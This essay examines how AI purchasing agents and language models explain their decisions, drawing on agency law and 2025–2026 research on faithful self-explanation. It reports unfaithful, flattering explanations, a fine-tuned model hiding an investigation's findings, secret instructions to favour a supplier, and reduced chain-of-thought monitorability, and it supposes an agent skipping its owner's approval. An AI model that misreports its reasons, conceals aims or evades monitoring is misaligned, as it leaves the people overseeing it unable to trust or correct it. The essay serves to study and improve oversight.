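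Doshi-Velez and colleagues report two reasons for the difference. Jurors who expected to defend their verdict in public might choose a popular one over a legally correct one. And if every inference they drew were open to challenge, trials would drag on and people would lose confidence in the results. Explanation also matters less because defendants have other protections against a bad jury, including lawyers who can question witnesses. The seriousness of the decision can't explain the difference, since a defendant has no sentence to challenge unless the jury convicts him.

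The same official may have to explain one decision but not another. A judge can rule on a request for a hearing with little or no explanation. A government agency has to explain a new policy to the public, but once the policy is in force, it usually needs to show only that a particular decision wasn't arbitrary. Decisions about national security may need no explanation.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues think that AI systems don't need the jury's protection from social pressure, because they don't feel any. This was reasonable in 2017 for a program that scores loan applications. It is less certain for a language model, because developers train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and a model can learn to give answers that people like. The jury's other protection, against endless challenges, would be more useful to a company that uses AI agents. If every supplier could contest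 every order, the bakery would be better off choosing flour by habit again.

### Whether having to explain improves a decision

The argument for protecting juries assumes that people decide differently if they know they will have to explain themselves. Psychologists have tested this many times. In 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and found that the need to explain can improve a judgement, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

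People who expect to be questioned think harder and more self-critically only if they learn about the questioning before they form an opinion and don't know what the questioner thinks. The questioner should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how the person reached the decision, not just how it turned out.

Tetlock's 1983 experiment shows why it matters when people learn that they will have to explain themselves. Participants read evidence from a murder case, and those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. The order of the evidence made little difference to participants who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict. But it still swayed those who found out only afterwards, when they had already formed an impression.

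People tend to move towards what they know the questioner wants to hear, and if they have already committed themselves, they look for arguments in their own defence. Even under good conditions, extra effort doesn't always help. Some people who expect to justify a prediction pay more attention to irrelevant details, presumably so that they don't seem to have missed anything.

The bakery's owner could apply these findings to a human buyer. If she tells him in January that she will ask how he compares suppliers, and doesn't mention that she is fond of the mill, he has a reason to find out why its deliveries came late. If she instead phones him in June, furious that he has signed with another firm, he will probably list everything the mill did wrong.

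It is less clear that an AI agent would choose better because somebody will question it. A program that computes a reliability score gets the same result whether or not anyone asks about it later. The people who build it may still take more care, since an engineer who expects customers to query the score is more likely to consider whose fault a late delivery was. If the agent uses a language model, having to give its reasons before it chooses a mill may also change its choice, because the model generates each word based on what it has already written. Only a test would show whether the new choice was better.

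### How well people know their own reasons

The buyer might also be sincere but wrong about why he dropped the mill. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of such errors in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one study, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned its position when asked for a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

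Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe what causes their choices, so they infer a cause from common beliefs about why people choose things, such as that shoppers choose stockings for their quality. If the belief fits the case, the reason they give is correct, but an outsider with the same belief could have given it too. Nisbett and Wilson didn't deny that people usually know some things about themselves that others don't, such as what they were paying attention to and what they intended to do.

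Petter Johansson and colleagues went further in 2005 and asked people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed each of 120 participants fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

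Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of cases. Johansson and colleagues also counted people who said afterwards that they had suspected something, which brought the total to no more than 26%. The others explained why they preferred a face they had turned down a moment earlier. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, though the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers found these explanations about as confident and detailed as the ones for unswapped photographs.

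This effect, known as choice blindness, is worrying because a listener couldn't have told the explanation given by the man with the earrings from a true one by how it sounded. It doesn't prove that people invent their reasons for the choices they really make, because he faced a situation that almost never occurs outside a laboratory.

Both experiments also concerned quick choices with little at stake. A buyer who spends three weeks comparing mills, emails the owner about them and follows a checklist has much more to draw on when explaining his choice than a shopper glancing at stockings. He can report that he followed the checklist, and the owner can check the emails to see whether he did. He is least reliable about what he never wrote down, such as whether he would have been more patient with the late deliveries if he had liked the miller.

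### Whether to ask more of AI than of people

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argue that people already expect too much of AI. They argue that human decision-makers are opaque too, and that nobody asks a judge to describe what her neurons were doing. People accept an explanation in terms of what someone believed and wanted, and they think AI systems should explain themselves at that level. In their view, insisting on the inner workings as well applies a double standard, which could keep a useful system from being used.

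The purchasing agent could meet their standard fairly easily. It would tell the owner that it wanted reliable flour, judged the mill unreliable because its score had fallen to 61, and so ordered elsewhere. A human buyer would say much the same. But the owner can infer more from the buyer's words, because she knows roughly how people think. When he calls the mill unreliable, she can assume he isn't blaming the miller for finding her loading dock closed. She can't assume that about a score, and this one did count the closed dock against the mill. The agent may therefore have to say more than the buyer to leave her equally well informed.

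Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend the double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022). They describe two kinds of situation in which people should demand more transparency from an algorithm than from a person, and they apply their argument to automated transport.

The bakery example partly supports their side. If a human buyer misjudges the mill, the owner can tell him that the dock was closed, and he'll understand what follows. With the purchasing agent, somebody has to find the part of the software that counts a delay against the supplier, whoever caused it. The software company's other customers may be dropping suppliers because of the same fault, so its engineers need a more detailed explanation than anyone would ask of a buyer. The owner doesn't need that detail, and would learn more from one sentence about the loading dock than from a printout of the model's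 internal numbers.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend holding AI to a standard similar to the one for people, for now. In general, they say, an AI system should be able to explain itself wherever the law would require a person to. That way, companies can't use software to avoid giving explanations they would otherwise owe, and developers don't have to pay for explanations that nobody is entitled to.

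Under this rule, the purchasing agent must tell the owner why it dropped the mill, since a human buyer would have to tell her if she asked. It doesn't owe the miller an explanation, because a human buyer wouldn't either. But the miller loses the chance to phone someone he has dealt with for years. That buyer would probably have told him about the late deliveries, and the miller could have explained about the dock. No law required that conversation, so a rule that copies people's legal duties won't replace it.

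The rule is also harder to apply than it looks, because people and AI systems fail to explain themselves for different reasons. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that a person can usually explain a decision later without having planned to. A doctor who gave no reason for a diagnosis can still give one if her patient sues, though she may misremember and will want to look competent. An AI system can store its inputs, intermediate steps and outputs exactly, and someone can run it again on the same case, but it stores these records only if its designers planned for it.

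They must also decide in advance which facts to store. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that if nobody recorded people's ages, nobody can find out later whether a system was using something else as a stand-in for age. Likewise, if the purchasing agent recorded only that three deliveries to the dock were late, rerunning it will not reveal whose fault that was, though the buyer might remember the builders' van that blocked the entrance.

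If the agent did record the cause of each delay, the owner can have it score the mill again without those three deliveries and see whether it would still have ordered elsewhere. She can't rerun the buyer's decision from last spring as if the dock had been open. This advantage over the buyer is smaller for an agent built on a language model, which may give different answers to the same question, and whose developer may have replaced the model by the time she asks.

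The dispute is easier to settle if we separate when an agent must explain itself from how good the explanation must be. It makes sense to start with the human rules for when an explanation is due, because the owner needs to know why she lost a supplier whether a person or an AI made the decision. But the human standard is a poor model for how good the explanation must be. People accept a buyer's word partly because there is often nothing better, and partly because they know him and can fire him if he lies. An AI agent offers neither assurance, but its designers can make it keep evidence that no human buyer could. It is reasonable to ask for that evidence where a mistake would be serious, even though nobody asks people for it.

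### Where agency law fits AI agents badly

Section 8.11 of the Restatement doesn't bind the AI purchasing agent, because the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons. Kleinberger's (2011) textbook describes agency law as a system of categories and consequences, in which anyone who counts as an agent owes a duty of loyalty. Software doesn't legally count as an agent, so it owes none of these duties.

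The company that sold the software might be the bakery's agent instead. A court would look at how the two actually deal with each other, and DeMott notes that a contract that otherwise creates an agency relationship can't remove fiduciary duties by disclaiming them. But selling the bakery a tool doesn't make the company its agent, just as selling it a delivery van wouldn't make the van dealer its agent.

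Automated services have already raised this question. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) describes a case about Priceline, a travel website that let customers name a price for a hotel room without choosing the hotel. Its system accepted a bid only if Priceline could get a room for less, and the company kept the difference without telling the customer. Some customers sued, arguing that Priceline was their travel agent and had no right to a secret profit. They lost because the court didn't accept that Priceline was their agent, and an ordinary seller doesn't have to tell customers how much it makes on a room.

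Legal scholars have nevertheless used agency law to work out what AI agents should do. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a review of 21 peer-reviewed papers on governing such agents, includes two that take this approach, both from 2025. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* identifies familiar problems between principals and agents: the agent knows more than the principal, has discretion, and may not be loyal. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will work. An employer can offer a human buyer a bonus, monitor his work and sue him if he cheats, but a bonus doesn't motivate software, and software may make decisions too quickly and obscurely for anyone to monitor. *AI Agents and the Law*, by Mark Riedl and Deven Desai, argues that computer scientists have thought carefully about how to make an agent do what its user wants, but much less about loyalty and the third parties the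 agent deals with.

It is hard even to say what an AI agent knows, which matters because the law often treats a principal as knowing what her agent knows. DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, imagines an art collector, Isabella, whose agent Bernard buys land for her museum. Before the sale, Bernard learns that a woman, Maisie, has a claim on the land that doesn't appear in the public records, but he doesn't tell Isabella. If Isabella had known of the claim, she would have had to respect it. The law treats her as if she had known, so Maisie keeps her claim.

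DeMott's justification is that an agent may be reluctant to give the principal unwelcome news. If ignorance protected Isabella, she would have a reason to hire agents who kept such news from her. The bakery owner could get the same protection more easily by setting her purchasing agent not to forward complaints about flour.

Now suppose that the new mill emails the agent to say that a batch of flour may contain traces of peanut, and a customer falls ill. If a human buyer had read and understood the email, the law would treat the bakery as knowing about the risk. With an AI agent, the email might have sat unopened in the inbox, the agent might have passed it to the language model along with fifty others, or the model might have written a summary that mentioned the peanuts. None of these events, on its own, clearly amounts to knowing about the risk.

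A court could treat the bakery as knowing everything that reached the inbox. That would be hard on a company that receives thousands of messages, but would give it a strong incentive to look for warnings. Or the court could ask what a competent buyer would have noticed, which avoids the question of what software can know. Either way, it would help to have a record of which messages the agent opened and what it did with them.

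The limits of an AI agent's authority raise a similar problem. Under the Restatement, a human agent has actual authority to do what he reasonably believes the principal wants when he acts. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* illustrates this with the case of Frank Koricic, who had signed medical papers for his elderly mother for years. When she moved into a nursing home in Omaha in 2005, he signed the admission forms in the office while she stayed in her room. One form, marked at the top as not required for admission, was an agreement to take any dispute to arbitration instead of court. After her death, he sued the home for negligence, and the home tried to hold him to the agreement. The court decided his mother had authorised him to sign whatever the home required, but not to give up her right to a trial.

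A purchasing agent could easily do what Frank did. It might tick a box on the new mill's order form that accepts arbitration, though the order would have gone through without it. A court can still apply part of the legal test by asking how a reasonable person would have understood the owner's instructions. But the court must also consider any meaning the agent actually knew the principal intended, and it can't question software about that under oath. Riedl and Desai see a close parallel between implied authority in law and what computer scientists call the value alignment problem. In both, an agent has to act on instructions that don't cover everything the principal cares about.

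The owner may also be worse off than Frank's mother. The law limits what a human agent can commit a principal to, but a court that treats the software as a mere tool may regard the tick as the owner's own. When a human agent acts without authority, the principal can still ratify the act, or adopt it afterwards, but DeMott explains that she can do so only if she knows the material facts. If the same rule applied to software, paying the mill's first invoice wouldn't bind the owner to arbitration unless somebody had told her about the box.

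The duty of loyalty in agency law forbids more than obvious betrayal, so an AI agent could fall short of it even though nobody can bribe it with a holiday. DeMott's *Disloyal Agents* gives the example of a jockey who agrees to take $5,000 from a gambler if his horse wins. Both he and the horse's owner want it to win, but she may also want it fit for next month's race, and the money gives him a reason to push it harder than she would like. He breaches his duty if he takes the money without telling her, even though the horse wins.

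The company that sells the purchasing agent could take money in the same way. Suppose the new mill pays the company a commission on every order, and the company's engineers then raise the minimum reliability score from 60 to 65. The agent could truthfully tell the owner that the old mill had scored 61 and needed 65. She would know how the agent applied the rule but not why the rule had changed. She would have to ask the company about the commission, because the agent may have no record of it.

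Loyalty is harder still when one agent serves two clients. DeMott describes an English law firm that acted for both sides in a property sale. It didn't tell the seller that the buyer had recently left prison after a fraud conviction, or that the firm had lent him the deposit. It couldn't be open with one client without betraying the other. A software company that sells purchasing agents to bakeries and sales agents to mills could be in the same position every day. If the mill's agent knows the mill would accept a lower price, and both agents send their data to the same company, each client has reason to ask how the company uses that data.

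A principal can consent to a conflict of interest, but section 8.06 of agency law makes this difficult. Before she consents, the agent must disclose every material fact that would affect her judgement, unless she already knows it or doesn't want to know. Her consent must also cover a particular transaction, or a type of transaction she could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. If the software company were the owner's agent, a line in its terms of service saying it "may receive payments from partners" would probably not be enough. If it only sold her a product, section 8.06 doesn't apply, and she would have to rely on her contract or consumer law to find out about the commission.

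## How to tell whether an agent's explanation is true

When the bakery's owner asks her purchasing agent why it dropped a supplier, she will nearly always get an answer. If a language model writes it, the answer will be fluent and mention business concerns such as price and late deliveries. She can check the price against an invoice, but a correct price doesn't prove that the agent dropped the supplier because of it.

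### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people or resembles the reasons a person would give, and faithful if it names what actually produced the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), argues that language models' explanations of their own decisions are highly plausible but questionably faithful.

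Suppose the purchasing agent stops buying eggs from a farm because the farm sends its invoices on paper. Giving that reason would be a faithful explanation, even though it sounds petty. Saying that the eggs cost too much would sound much more sensible, but it may be false.

A language model can easily write a sensible explanation because it generates each word to fit the text so far. When someone asks why the agent dropped the farm, the model receives a record of the prices, the delivery dates and the decision, and continues from there. It has learned from human writing that buyers drop suppliers over price, so it can give price as the reason whatever led to the decision. Shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study did something similar when they said they had chosen among identical stockings for their quality. In some agents, the explanation comes from a different program than the decision. The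 agent uses a scoring formula to drop the farm, and a language model that had no part in the decision writes the email about it.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a language model has no access to the process that generates its outputs, so its explanations are unlikely to come from introspection. They add that models tend to agree with the people they talk to. If the owner asks, "Was it the price?", the model may say yes even if price wasn't the reason. They also cite studies in which people found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong, so a persuasive explanation can make a mistake harder to notice.

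### Testing an explanation by changing the case

Since the owner can't judge faithfulness from the wording, she has to look at what the explanation implies about other cases. If the agent dropped the farm over price, it should have kept the farm at a lower price. Doshi-Velez and colleagues turned this idea into a definition. Call the decision-making system f and the case it decided x. An explanation of that decision amounts to a simple rule, e(x), which a person can apply to the same facts. The rule is faithful near x if it gives the same result as f when somebody changes the facts slightly. To measure this, a tester can make a set of slightly changed cases and count how often the two agree:

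agreement = changed cases in which the rule and the system give the same result ÷ all changed cases

The changes have to be small because nobody expects an explanation to hold everywhere. In one example, the explanation of how a doctor treated a frail, elderly patient needn't apply to a young cancer patient, but it should apply to another elderly patient who is slightly less frail.

The tester doesn't need to see inside the system, so the company that sells it can keep its code secret. The test also identifies the cases in which the explanation fails. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require explanations that hold a certain proportion of the time, or in certain kinds of case. The test is harder to run when the system doesn't work from a list of facts. A tester can easily change the price of eggs in a spreadsheet, but to find out whether a security system treats men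 and women differently, they would need pictures of two faces that differ only in gender.

Agreement alone can make an explanation look better than it is. Suppose the farm charges $3.40 for a dozen eggs, a rival charges $3.10, and the agent says it dropped the farm because of price. The software company makes 20 copies of the case, changes one or two facts in each, and runs the agent on all of them without placing any orders. An observer who knows the original case and the decision predicts what the agent will do in each copy.

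Before she sees the explanation, she doesn't know which facts matter, so she predicts every time that the agent will drop the farm again. After reading it, she predicts that the agent will keep the farm whenever its eggs cost no more than the rival's, and drop it otherwise.

| Change to the case | Copies | What the agent did | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
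| Farm's price cut to $3.10 or less | 6 | Kept the farm | 0 | 6 |
| Same price cut, but deliveries a day later | 2 | Dropped the farm | 2 | 0 |
| Electronic invoices instead of paper | 2 | Kept the farm | 0 | 0 |
| Other facts, such as the type of carton | 10 | Dropped the farm | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | | 12 | 16 |

The explanation agrees with the agent in 16 of the 20 copies, or 80%. But the observer was right in 12 without it, so it added only four correct predictions, a gain of 20 percentage points. Since she had made eight mistakes, this is half the improvement that was possible:

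gain = (16 − 12) ÷ (20 − 12) = 0.5

Price was therefore only part of the reason. The two copies with electronic invoices are the most useful to the owner, because the agent kept the farm at $3.40 in both. She can ask the farmer to email his invoices, which may suit him better than cutting his price by 30 cents. If the agent had explained that the farm charged more than its rival and also sent paper invoices, the observer would have predicted 18 copies correctly, for a gain of 0.75.

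Now suppose the agent ignores price and looks only at the invoices, but still gives price as its reason. It drops the farm in 18 of the 20 copies. An observer who never saw the explanation and always predicts that the agent will drop the farm is right 18 times. An observer who relies on the explanation is right only 10 times. The explanation is false but still matches the agent's choice half the time, so we have to compare the two observers to see that it made predictions worse.

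Twenty copies are too few for a firm conclusion. In the first version, the explanation corrected six of the observer's predictions and turned two correct ones wrong. If each of those eight changes were equally likely to help or hurt, six or more would help about one time in seven.

### How much self-explanations help an observer

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues ran this kind of test in February 2026 on 18 language models, including models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered yes-or-no questions and explained its answers. One question was whether an employee was likely to leave a company soon, given facts such as her age, salary, overtime and commute. Others were about heart disease, income, and whom a car should hit when it can't avoid hitting someone.

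The researchers took the changed cases from seven public datasets instead of inventing them, choosing records that differed from the original by no more than two facts. This kept out absurd combinations, such as a pregnant man, and produced 7,000 pairs of cases. Five language models then acted as observers and predicted each answer with and without the explanation.

Each of the 18 models' explanations raised the observers' accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. This was between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement, compared with 50% for the egg farm's explanation. Even the best model's explanations therefore left about two-thirds of the observers' mistakes uncorrected.

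Some of those mistakes were unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. To measure this, Mayne and colleagues put the questions to two of the models repeatedly. An observer who knew each model's most common answers would have achieved 78% of the possible improvement for one model and 91% for the other. The improvement from the explanations was only about 35% of what was possible for both models, so inconsistency accounts for only a minor part of the shortfall.

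On average, the explanations achieved 43% of the possible improvement for questions about diabetes but only 6% for the dilemmas about cars. In one dilemma, four men would die if the car continued straight ahead and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that when the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. Someone who read only the first answer would have thought the model was following its stated principle, but its choice depended on the victims' sex. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

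Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in about 6% to 9% of cases for the larger models and up to 15% for the smallest. The researchers think this was mostly because the models had trouble putting into words how they used the facts most relevant to the task, not because of a hidden prejudice. When models predicted people's incomes, for example, changing someone's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their race or sex did not. Whatever the cause, at a 6% rate a bakery owner who reads a hundred explanations a month would get about six highly misleading ones and couldn't tell which they were.

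The study also offers evidence on whether models have any special access to their own reasons. The researchers replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. The models' own explanations did slightly better, whereas the swap should have made no difference if explanations were only plausible stories. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations achieved 35.9% of the possible improvement, compared with 31.7% for the replacements. The advantage in the other families was between 1.7 and 3.0 percentage points.

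Herrewijnen and colleagues seem to be wrong that models have no access to how they decide, but most of the benefit of a model's explanation doesn't depend on that access. A capable outsider who sees the case and the answer can usually guess a reason that is nearly as useful. The model's explanation may also be a guess, so it deserves the most suspicion when a decision is unusual and an obvious guess is most likely to be wrong.

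The observers in this study were language models, but an agent's explanations are mostly for people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar comparison that included both human users and language models, and Mayne and colleagues report that its results were also positive.

Answering yes or no about a short list of facts is still much simpler than negotiating with suppliers for three weeks, as an agent might. Mayne and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out how to extend their measure to free text. They add that the measure is an average, so it may not give enough assurance where a single failure would be serious, and that the models had no clear incentive to mislead anyone.

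### How wording, training and instructions change what a model reports

A tester can also change something that shouldn't matter and check whether the model's report stays the same. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, ran such a test in March on GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. He gave each model the impossible task of submitting data to a system that rejected every submission, each time for a new reason. At every step, the model also had to describe its state and rate its distress from 1 to 7.

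Szeider offered the models a tool described as a way to reset their internal state if they noticed "strain". The models' distress ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points right after they used it, even though the tool had no effect on the task and none of the 200 runs succeeded. When Szeider offered a tool that only checked the system's status, ratings fell by 0 to 0.57 points, depending on the model.

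He then told the models to base their ratings only on the task's results and to treat the tool's language as cosmetic. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after they used the tool. Claude stopped using it, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

Szeider offers two interpretations. The models may have written whatever suited the tool's description, or the description may have changed something inside them that they then reported accurately, as a patient might feel less pain after taking a sugar pill. Either way, the ratings don't show how the task is going. The bakery's owner should be equally careful if her agent reports that it is "confident" in a new mill after using a tool described as verifying suppliers. She needs to know what the tool checked, because the description alone might have produced the confidence.

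Szeider tested reports about a model's state. In August, Nguyen and colleagues, who proposed treating an AI system as a "proxy actor", studied a model's reasons for its decisions. They fine-tuned three smaller models, meaning they trained them further on a particular set of examples. One version of each model learned ordinary rules about fairness and cheating, and another learned self-interested opposites of those rules. The researchers then gave the models 100 dilemmas, such as whether an administrator should disclose that an unqualified person had been chosen through favouritism.

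Two of the researchers read a sample of answers without knowing which version of a model had written them. Before fine-tuning, 40% of the sampled answers from a Llama model cited rules or professional limits, and another 40% cited moral principles such as honesty. After the self-interested training, 85% gave self-interested reasons, such as protecting a reputation. In one case, this version chose to report that an investigation had found no problems, because the truth might damage the company. The same training changed a Qwen model less, and it still gave moral reasons about 70% of the time.

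The system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user writes to it, had an even stronger effect. When the instructions favoured honesty and fairness, every sampled answer from the Llama model cited moral principles, even from the version trained on self-interest. With the opposite instructions, 85% of the original model's answers were self-interested.

These results show that a company can change the reasons a model gives with a paragraph that its customers never see. The reasons could still be faithful, because training or instructions that change what a model does should also change the reasons it gives, if those reasons are true. The owner of the bakery would learn more from her agent's explanation if she could also read its system prompt.

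A firm, consistent explanation isn't necessarily true either. Nguyen and colleagues found that the models trained on self-interest stated and followed a clear position more explicitly than the others. They observe that such an account is harder to contest than a vague or contradictory one. They also argue that accountability rests on the explanation an actor offers, so even an explanation composed afterwards can reveal a model's priorities. That may be enough for an auditor studying the model in general, but not for a court deciding who should pay for one decision.

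### Whether the tests measure faithfulness

In July, Herrewijnen and colleagues challenged the tests themselves. Many of the tests change or delete part of what a model reads and then check whether its answer changes as its explanation implies. They raise three objections:

- Language models can give different answers to an identical question, so a single changed answer proves little.
- Trivial edits can change an answer too. If deleting a comma is enough to make an agent keep the egg farm, a tester can't be sure that the new price did it.
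- A model may fall back on what it learned in training when a tester deletes information. Models sometimes still judge whether a review is positive after someone has removed every word that expresses an opinion.

They also warn that artificial cases may contain patterns that a model can exploit to pass the test without revealing its reasoning.

A careful tester can deal with much of this. The software company could run each copy of the egg case ten times and use the most common decision. It could also make more copies in which only the punctuation differs, to measure how often the agent's decision changes for no good reason. Mayne and colleagues avoided the problem of deleted information by replacing facts with other facts from real records. They also varied their instructions to the models and reached the same conclusions. Herrewijnen and colleagues explicitly leave tests of prediction out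 of their discussion, so their objections apply most directly to tests that delete words.

Two systems can make the same decisions in different ways, which limits any test of this kind. The agent might compare the price of eggs with the rival's price, or it might calculate the profit on each cake. If both methods give the same decision in every changed case, no observer can tell which one the agent used. This may not matter to the owner, who mainly wants to know which changes would bring the farm back. But an engineer who has to repair the software needs to know which calculation it performs. An explanation must therefore meet a higher standard to be "faithful" for the engineer than for the owner, and prediction tests can show only whether it meets the owner's.

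The 2026 findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A model's explanation can help people predict its answers about diabetes even though a tool's description can shift the model's distress rating. Mayne and colleagues changed facts relevant to a decision, Szeider changed wording irrelevant to the task, and Nguyen and colleagues changed the model's training and instructions. The real disagreement is over whether a model has any access to its own internal processes. The small advantage of a model's own explanations is evidence against the view that it has none.

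Herrewijnen and colleagues prefer to judge explanations by whether they help people make good decisions, though they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. They propose treating a self-explanation as an argument for a person to examine. This suits the tax preparer who reviews a draft return before filing it. But if an agent has already cancelled the farm's orders, nobody can examine its argument in time. For such agents in high-stakes work, the researchers say self-explanations alone are not enough.

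### Reasoning written before the agent acts

Many agents, including some that drive cars, write out a chain of thought before they act. This text has an advantage over an explanation requested later, because the agent can't have written it in response to a complaint. It may also be part of what causes the action. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent uses its written reasoning to choose later actions and may store it in memory, so one unsupported assumption can affect many decisions.

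Still, a model can write its reasons first and leave out the one that mattered. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "Hint: B". If the model answers B with the hint and C without it, the hint determined the answer, and an accurate chain of thought should mention it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) reported that models often failed to mention such hints.

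Mayne and colleagues object that this test becomes less informative as models improve, because better models are less easily swayed by hints, which leaves fewer cases to study. They repeated their own prediction test using chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users, and again found that the text helps with prediction on average. The two results are compatible, since chains of thought can be informative on average and still omit the decisive factor in a particular case.

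If an agent's chain of thought doesn't mention a plan, that is only weak evidence that the agent never considered it. If the purchasing agent wrote that it would skip the owner's approval because she was on holiday, the owner has good reason to investigate, but if it wrote nothing of the kind, she can't conclude that it never considered doing so. This evidence may also be getting weaker. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in its GPT-6 Astra model, meaning that it is harder to detect misconduct by reading the model's reasoning.

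Yuan and colleagues try to improve the reasoning before the agent acts on it. Their system writes several lines of reasoning, searches them for steps that the evidence doesn't support, and repairs only those steps. In one example, an agent correctly named the book series *Animorphs*, but only after assuming without evidence that a phrase in the question referred to one of its books. On one set of questions that required combining several documents, a small Llama model got 43.7% of answers exactly right with this method, compared with 38.3% using ordinary step-by-step reasoning. A method in which several copies of a model debate achieved 43.1%.

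Yuan and colleagues call reasoning "faithful" when evidence supports each step, but such reasoning may not name what caused the decision. The egg farm charges 30 cents more than its rival, so an agent that cited the farm's price would pass their audit even if it had looked only at the invoices. The audit is still useful, because a reason without evidence can't justify a decision, even if that reason caused the decision.

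### Training models to report truthfully

Models learn to write plausible explanations from human writing, so perhaps they can learn to write faithful ones from examples of their own behaviour. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They asked the model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint and recorded how its answers changed. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint from a new question would change the answer, and what the new answer would be.

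Before this training, the model got the whole prediction right 8.9% of the time. It predicted that the hint had made a difference in 8.6% of cases, though the researchers had arranged for hints to matter in about half. After training, it was right 83.4% of the time. A Llama model trained the same way to predict Qwen's answers was right 58.1% of the time. As in the study by Mayne and colleagues, a model explained itself better than an outsider could, but the advantage here was much larger.

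The researchers also replaced some of the numbers inside the model with numbers from a different sentence and asked the copy what the model would then write. Training raised the copy's share of exactly right answers from 5% to 64%.

To get these results, somebody first had to run tests to find the right answers for training. Such tests are easy to run for a hint in a quiz but much harder for an agent that weighs forty facts about a mill. Training also changed the copy, so it was explaining the original model rather than itself. Li and colleagues warn that when the stakes are high, people must always check such explanations with more rigorous methods, and that a model that understands itself better may also be better at deceiving people.

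A company can't assume that its agent's explanations have become more truthful just because its decisions have improved. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports on models trained with explanations that researchers had constructed to fit the models' own predictions. This raised the larger models' faithfulness scores by 0.09 to 0.29 points, depending on the style of explanation. Training on the correct answers to the same tasks often raised the scores by less than 0.01 or lowered them.

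Other researchers have trained models to admit misconduct, including secret aims. This could help with the commission in the previous section, where a new mill secretly pays the company that sells the purchasing agent. Suppose the company instructs the agent to favour that mill and not to tell anyone. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) created similar situations in *Spilling the Beans*. In one, an agent booking flights for conference visitors had secret instructions to use only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more.

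The researchers first fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then admitted whether its answer was true. None of these conversations involved secret aims. When the researchers later questioned the model after tasks in which it had a secret aim, it usually admitted the aim, despite instructions to conceal it. They measured this with a score that is 1 for a perfect method and falls with missed secret aims or false alarms. The original model scored 0 because it always denied having a secret aim. The trained model scored 0.98 and falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases.

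The training made the model admit its secret aims but didn't stop it from pursuing them. The share of details it revealed about those aims ranged from 28% in one task to 100% in another. The model denied more when the researchers began with an open question about its secret objective than when they began with a multiple-choice one. Asking whether it had done anything harmful worked less well, partly because overpaying for a flight isn't obviously harmful.

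Every secret aim in this experiment was written in the model's instructions. Engineers could instead make the agent favour the new mill by training it on thousands of examples in which that mill wins, which would leave no instruction for the agent to report. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) addresses this harder problem, describing models that learned bad behaviour from narrow examples and then behaved badly more generally. A model that had learned to tell obvious lies might report only that it can claim the moon is made of cheese, which anyone with the training examples already knows. A more useful report would be that it gives false information. In three such tests, models without training in self-reporting gave no correct reports. Models with that training gave some general reports, but in one of the tests a rival method produced more.

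Another approach is OpenAI's "confessions". According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer and rewarded honesty in the confession separately from success at the task. The models rarely failed to report misbehaviour. But because the same network writes both the answer and the confession, training it to confess could in theory make it worse at its ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* therefore puts honest reporting in an add-on that is switched off while the model does its task.

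A model can learn to confess that it broke a rule if it can detect that it did, but an agent that mistakenly attributes its decision about the farm to price can't confess an error it hasn't detected. To find that kind of error, someone still has to change the price and see what the agent does. Mayne and colleagues suggest using their measure as a training target, so that models learn to give explanations that predict their behaviour. If a company does this, its customers will need new test cases, because a model's explanations may predict its behaviour correctly in the cases it trained on and still mislead people about the rest.

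## What an agent must record and report so that its actions can be explained later

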